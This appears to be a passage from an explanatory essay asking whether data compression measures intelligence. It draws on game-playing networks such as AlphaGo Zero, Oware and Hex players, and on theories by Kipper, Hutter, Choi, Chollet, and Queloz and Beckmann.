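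Neumann and Gros compared networks' value estimates for Connect Four positions with the results of perfect play. The estimates were most accurate for common positions and got steadily worse for rarer ones. This is surprising because the common positions, which come early in the game, are the hardest to solve. The time a conventional solver needed fell exponentially as positions became rarer. Larger networks were more accurate overall.

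An example shows why a network might treat common and rare positions differently. Suppose that a record contains a million different positions, that $\alpha$ is exactly 1, and that the rarest position appears once. The most common position then appears a million times, and the 1,000 most common ones make up 52% of the record. If storing a separate answer for a position takes 30 bits and saves 2 bits each time the position appears, the savings equal the storage after 15 appearances. About 67,000 positions appear at least that often, and together they make up 81% of the record. For the other 933,000, only patterns that many of them share can save bits.

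A high compression ratio for game records could therefore come largely from common positions. Encoding common and rare positions separately would show whether the network also predicts the rare ones well. Neumann and Gros point out that the chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues did better on puzzles when training sampled all positions equally often instead of by their frequency in human games.

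One theory of why larger language models perform better is that they learn separate skills in order of frequency, each taking up a fixed amount of the network's capacity, so a larger network has room for rarer skills. The results for Connect Four only partly fit this theory. It predicts a sudden rise in error where a network runs out of room, but Neumann and Gros found a gradual one, probably because positions are not separate skills.

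In checkers and Oware, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games, players capture pieces until hardly any are left, so games often end in the same few positions. These endings are among the most common positions in the training data, although even a simple search can play them well. In Oware, larger networks evaluated the endings better and the openings worse. As the largest network trained, its estimates for early positions improved and then got worse, while its estimates for late positions kept improving.

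Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgets openings because the correct values of openings keep changing as the player improves, while those of endings stay almost fixed. But removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem. Their analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once, which are the majority. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the decline doesn't mark the limit of good play.

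In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Neumann and Gros add that the larger Oware networks had a lower value error overall, which means a shorter code for the results of the games. Beyond a certain size, these networks therefore seem to have compressed the results better while playing worse, though each network trained on its own games, so the data differed. Chess and Go games usually end with many arrangements of pieces still possible, and Neumann and Gros don't count either among the games that end the way Oware does.

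## Would a high compression ratio show intelligence?

In Oware, the largest networks seem to have compressed game results better than smaller networks but played worse. Many researchers nevertheless see a close link between compression and intelligence. One argument for this link starts from how game programs evaluate positions.

### Intuition and lookup tables

In *Intuition, intelligence, data compression*, Kipper (2021) uses chess and Go programs as models of human thinking. He divides them into a search function, which looks ahead, and a value function, which evaluates a position directly. Strong human players sense which side is better before they calculate. Kipper argues that this intuition plays the same role as a value function and works in essentially the same way.

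But a value function also resembles a lookup table, since both take a position and return an answer. Kipper regards using an ordinary value function as a simpler and less accurate form of relying on a table. Paradoxically, the less accurate method seems more intelligent, because people usually take good intuition as a sign of intelligence but don't give the same credit for looking up an answer.

Kipper's solution is to make data compression a necessary condition for intelligence. A player who relies on a table can then be unintelligent even if every entry is correct, and one who relies on intuition can still be highly intelligent. He also argues on empirical grounds that every cognitive system has to compress data, because it solves complex problems with limited resources.

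The empirical reason is hard to dispute for Go, because a table with one move for every legal position would take about $10^{171}$ bits, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But weak players can't store the table either. An untrained network is as compact as a trained one, so a player can meet the condition of being compact and still play very badly.

Complete tables exist for chess endgames with up to seven pieces, so limited resources no longer rule them out. The argument then rests on the feeling that looking up answers isn't intelligent, and even that feeling doesn't depend on how much the answers are compressed. The Syzygy format needs far less space than a plain list of the same answers, but it hardly seems more intelligent. If compression distinguishes intuition from a table, it must be compression of a particular kind.

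### Text compression as an intelligence test

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation, with a test of text compression. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up the Hutter Prize, which puts this idea into practice by paying for shorter lossless encodings of a sample of Wikipedia. The sample was 100 megabytes at first and is now a gigabyte.

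Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, defend the idea with the sequence 4, 6, 8, 12, 14, 18, 20, 24. These are the odd primes plus one. Someone who notices this can shorten the sequence to a rule and predict that 30 and 32 come next. Maguire and colleagues therefore treat compression as reliable proof of understanding. They prefer it to the Turing test because a program can pass that test by exploiting a gullible judge, whereas the size of a compressed file doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

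Hutter's argument has two steps. Better compression means better prediction, and an agent has to predict its environment well to act well. The first step is a theorem about codes. For games, the second depends on whether the agent predicts what people play or which move wins. The network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one did, but it was the weaker player.

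In 2009, Mahoney himself raised the objection to the test that people could read, translate and answer questions better than computers but couldn't compress text efficiently. Maguire and colleagues reply that ordinary compression programs win only because they are faster, and that people would do better given enough time. They calculate from Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the entropy of English that a person could reduce the 100 megabytes to 12, a compression ratio of 8.3. The best program at the time reached 15.9 megabytes, a ratio of 6.3.

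No one has compressed the file by hand, though, and the 12 megabytes don't include the person's knowledge. A receiver could decode the message only with the same knowledge of English and of the world, applied in exactly the same way. A fair contest has to count the size of the decompressor, since the decompressor could otherwise contain the whole file. The lowest estimate of human memory mentioned earlier, $10^9$ bits, is 125 megabytes, which is more than the original text. Llama 2 has the same problem, because its weights take up far more space than the Wikipedia text it compressed.

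Whether the compressed size includes the weights matters for claims that better compressors are more capable models, such as the title of Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper on language models, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. A large model can encode a text in fewer bits than a small one and still have a lower compression ratio once the weights are counted. Among the chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues, the larger ones likewise played better but had lower ratios.

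Another objection is that people remember the gist of a text and forget the wording, whereas the prize requires every character to be reproduced. Maguire and colleagues answer that deciding what can safely be forgotten means separating the pattern from the noise, which lossless compression does. That is a reasonable answer if the goal is to find patterns of any kind, but a chess player needs only the patterns that affect the result. Some bits in a game record only identify which of several equally good moves someone played, and a player can ignore these without losing strength.

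### Four ways to play Go

Compression could be necessary for intelligence or sufficient for it, or the amount of compression could measure how intelligent a player is. The results for these three claims differ across the four players below. Each ratio compares the player's size with that of the table that lists one move for every position. The two network rows describe the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days and has about 48 million weights, counted here at 32 bits each.

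| Player | Size in bits | Compression ratio | Work for one move | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookup table | $10^{171}$ | 1 | One lookup | Perfect |
| Exhaustive minimax | 10,000 | $10^{167}$ | Every possible continuation | Perfect, but never finishes |
| Network without search | 1,536 million | $10^{162}$ | One evaluation | 3,055 Elo |
| Network with search | 1,544 million | $10^{162}$ | 5 seconds of search | 5,185 Elo |

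The size of minimax is based on the earlier assumption that it takes about a page of code. The last row allows a generous 8 million bits for the rules and the search program.

The ratio is a very poor measure of how intelligent a player is. It ranks minimax first by a factor of more than 100,000, although minimax would never finish computing a move. The network plays far better with search than without it, but the ratio ranks it slightly lower with search, because the search program makes the description about 0.5% longer.

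The ratio also depends more on the game than on the player. Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 positions in which someone has to move, and a table listing one move for each takes about 14,000 bits. If minimax also takes 10,000 bits for tic-tac-toe, its ratio is 1.4. Minimax chooses moves the same way in tic-tac-toe and Go, so the increase from 1.4 to $10^{167}$ comes entirely from Go's larger board and its rules.

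Minimax also counts against the claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence. It plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet few people would call that program intelligent. This suggests that we don't deny minimax is intelligent only because we have never seen a computer fast enough to run it in Go, where it would play astonishingly well.

Of the four players, only the table does not compress, which is consistent with Kipper's claim that compression is necessary for intelligence. The other three all compress, so the claim can't be used to tell them apart.

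*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) calls compression a necessary condition for minds but "clearly not a sufficient one". It also argues that a machine has to pass the Turing test within limited space and time, and that both the length of the stored information and the computation needed to decompress it matter. The limit on space would exclude the table, and the limit on time would exclude minimax. Both versions of the network would remain, but their ranking would depend on the time allowed, not on the size of the weights.

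### Answers per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds a measure from similar ingredients. The intelligence density of a system $S$ is

$$I(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)},$$

where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce for different inputs and $C(S)$ is its description length in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly.

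Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is $\log_2 100 / 700$, or about 0.01. Extending the table to all numbers below 100 gives 10,000 entries and lowers the density to about 0.0002 (Choi's figure of 0.00005 appears to be a mistake). The method taught in school needs only the single-digit table and about 100 bits of carrying rules, or 800 bits in total. For two $n$-digit numbers, its density is about $6.6n/800$, which keeps growing with $n$.

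Choi cares more about this growth than about the density itself. A system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit, and it memorizes if the description grows in step with the number of outputs. Choi applies this distinction to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. For conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the machine would need $10^{400}$ entries, and its density would be around $10^{-400}$.

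The same formula applies to the four Go players. If every legal position counts as an input with its own output, as every pair of numbers does in the multiplication example, $\log_2 N$ is about 566. Minimax again has the highest density, at 0.057, compared with 0.0000004 for the network and less than $10^{-168}$ for the table. Choi accepts this kind of result, noting that a bare program that repeats a simple step has the highest density but may be slow, and that storing intermediate results increases speed but lowers the density. On this account, a trained network has so many weights largely so that it can answer quickly.

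Minimax meets the criterion for knowing because the same program works on a Go board of any size, although in practice it would never make a move. AlphaGo Zero's network can beat every human on the standard 19 × 19 board, but it fails the criterion because its last layers fit only that board and a larger one would need more weights. Choi likewise holds that electronic circuits that add numbers of a fixed length compute correctly but don't know addition. Choi does list chess engines among the systems that know, but this assumes a program of fixed length that can handle ever larger boards.

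Choi also treats correctness as a separate question. A system can have a high density and still produce wrong answers, and Choi calls such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer. A game-playing network's density therefore doesn't show how well it plays, which is what most people want to know first.

### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones studied how much of a player's strength can come from computation instead of the weights. The players were trained on Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect its two edges of the board. Hex suits this experiment because the board can be any size and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could rate every player relative to perfect play.

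Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks of different depths and widths on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Within a run, the number of weights stays the same while the player starts with random moves and improves until its strength levels off. The best networks were about as strong as MoHex.

For some of the 9 × 9 snapshots, Jones then varied the size of the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. The same weights played much better with a larger search. Across networks, the minimum amounts of computation for a given rating followed

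$$\log_{10}(\text{search}) = -1.2\,\log_{10}(\text{training}) + 0.004\,\text{Elo} + 29 .$$

Ten times as much training therefore replaces about 15 times as much computation during play, until the search shrinks to a single position. With training held fixed, ten times as much computation during play adds 250 Elo points. Jones had expected computation during play to be worth much less than computation during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other at such a similar rate. He explains that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network for all of them.

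So two players of equal strength can have quite different weights, and a measure based on the weights alone would give them different scores. But Jones measured computation rather than description length, so the experiment doesn't show how many bits of stored information a given amount of search can replace.

In Hex, a measure based only on size also misses how much harder the game becomes on larger boards. Each extra row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven, but a minimax program for Hex has practically the same length on every board.

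Jones had also wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might indicate that a network had suddenly gained a key insight, but it rose smoothly. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The same win rate results if both players draw random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to their computation, and the highest number wins. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. If it holds more widely, strength in such games might depend less on a compact insight than on how many strategies a player has been able to try.

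### Breadth and learning

Other definitions of intelligence leave out the size of the player altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007 that Hutter summarizes as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game with an opponent. The score of an agent $A$ is

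$$\sum_E 2^{-K(E)}\, V(A, E),$$

where $V(A, E)$ is the reward that the agent can expect in environment $E$, and $K(E)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of that environment. The sum includes every environment that a program can simulate, and simple ones count for more.

This formula uses the compressed size of each environment, not of the agent, so an enormous agent and a tiny one get the same score if they earn the same rewards. The score depends on breadth across environments, and a network that plays only one game has almost none. If the shortest program for chess with an opponent took 2,400 bits, playing it perfectly would add at most $2^{-2400}$ to the score (with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1).

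The formula doesn't limit computation either. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealized design by Hutter. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Minimax is a short definition of the best play in Go, and AIXI is a short definition of the best behaviour in environments in general, but neither is useful as a practical player.

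François Chollet, another AI researcher, defines intelligence by how much skill a system gains relative to its experience and prior knowledge. AlphaGo Zero looks less impressive by this standard. A person who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in its first three days. A full comparison would also allow for what each knew at the start. The person would have a lifetime of experience with shapes and plans, while AlphaGo Zero had the rules and a search program.

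The lookup table and minimax gain no skill from experience, so their perfect play doesn't count as intelligence under Chollet's definition. The finished network doesn't learn during a game either. In AlphaZero, the training program acquires the skill. It also has more breadth than the weights, since nearly the same method produced players for chess, shogi and Go. Measuring the weight file can't capture these abilities, because they belong to the training program.

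When the numerator is the record of training games, a network that learns less efficiently from data gets a higher compression ratio. If one network needs ten million games to reach a certain strength and another of the same size needs one million, the first network's ratio is ten times the second's.

### Which structure does the code capture?

Compression and understanding often go together but are not the same. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains why with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later condensed the records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring terms. Kepler's laws capture regularities in the planets' motion, so they predict where Venus will be next year. The abbreviations might work for another catalogue,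 but they can't predict planetary positions because they only capture regularities in the notation.

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain depend on one another and makes data from that domain easier to predict and compress. Understanding is deeper if the model is shorter, more accurate and more widely applicable. They call compression the "representational shadow" of such a model. Even a zip program captures some structure, since it relies on repeated strings and common symbols, so when any compression succeeds, we still have to ask what the structure belongs to.

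Chess records contain several kinds of redundancy. Replacing the text of a move with an index into the list of legal moves shortens the record and requires only the rules. Shortening it further requires predicting which moves people play. A network that also encoded why those moves are good might shorten it a little more. The compression ratio combines these reductions and doesn't show how much comes from each.

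Queloz and Beckmann also suggest that human understanding tends to be simpler than a network's because people have to remember what they understand, teach it, and show others that they can be trusted. These pressures favour a few principles that are short enough to explain in a conversation. A network trained only for accuracy is under no such pressure, and it can develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. So a system that understands won't necessarily have a high compression ratio, since some of the pressure to be brief comes from human social life.

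They suggest recognizing understanding in practice by looking at predictions, difficult cases, "what if" questions, explanations and the pattern of errors. An agent with a limited but real model tends to fail where its assumptions are false, while an agent without one fails erratically. KataGo's losses to ring attacks are hard to classify by this standard. The losses follow a clear pattern, which could indicate a model with one faulty assumption, but training on many examples didn't reliably correct it.

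### Does compression need something to compress?

*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, a 2026 essay, denies that intelligence is compression. The essay has little standing. Its author used AI to polish the text, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against AI-assisted writing. The objection is still worth answering because it concerns an ambiguity in "compression" that also affects self-taught players.

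The essay distinguishes compressing an existing object, which means finding a shorter version of it, from writing a short program that produces something new. A program that prints a million digits of π doesn't summarize a list that someone already had. If "compression" includes such programs, then logic gates and crystals also compress, and the claim becomes true but uninformative. If it means only shortening existing objects, the claim leaves out the most impressive acts of intelligence. For example, when two women claimed the same child, King Solomon proposed cutting the child in two, and their reactions revealed the mother. He invented this test rather than finding it in what the women had told him.

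The essay uses AIXI to argue against equating intelligence with compression. AIXI's predictor favours short programs, but its planner searches through possible actions and doesn't compress anything. AlphaZero has a similar division between its network and its search.

The author disputes Kipper's claim that compression is at least necessary by returning to Block's machine, which stores its replies in a table. The author thinks a short program that gave exactly the same replies would be no more intelligent than the table, because both lack search and follow a fixed policy that someone else put there. The search criterion has its own difficulty with the four Go players. Minimax would pass because it finds every answer by search, but the network without search would fail even though its policy came from self-play rather than a programmer. The author also requires an agent to adapt when the problem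 changes, which is closer to Chollet's definition than to any property of a finished player.

Self-play seems to support the main objection. AlphaGo Zero had no expert games to compress and produced its own, so the player being assessed partly created the game record in the numerator of the compression ratio.

Queloz and Beckmann don't discuss the essay, but their account provides the best reply. In their formula, the ideal model $M$ minimizes

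$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M),$$

where $L$ is a description length and $\lambda$ sets the importance of a short model. The data $D_{\text{future}}$ don't exist yet when the model takes shape. People and networks can learn only from past data, but the test of what they learned is how well it fits data still to come. A code agreed on today can shorten the record of a game that no one has played. So compression in this sense needs a source of future data, not a finished object.

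The reply is even stronger in Go, because the rules determine the value of every position before anyone works it out. A network can be a short, approximate description of the complete table of those values, even though no one will ever write the table down. AlphaGo Zero's best moves were new to the people who watched it, but the rules had already determined how good they were, just as a digit of π is determined before anyone calculates it.

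The reply doesn't cover choosing the problem. The essay distinguishes finding a solution under a given standard from deciding what the standard should be, and no coding theorem helps with the second task. That task didn't arise for AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind chose the game and the rules of Go define winning.
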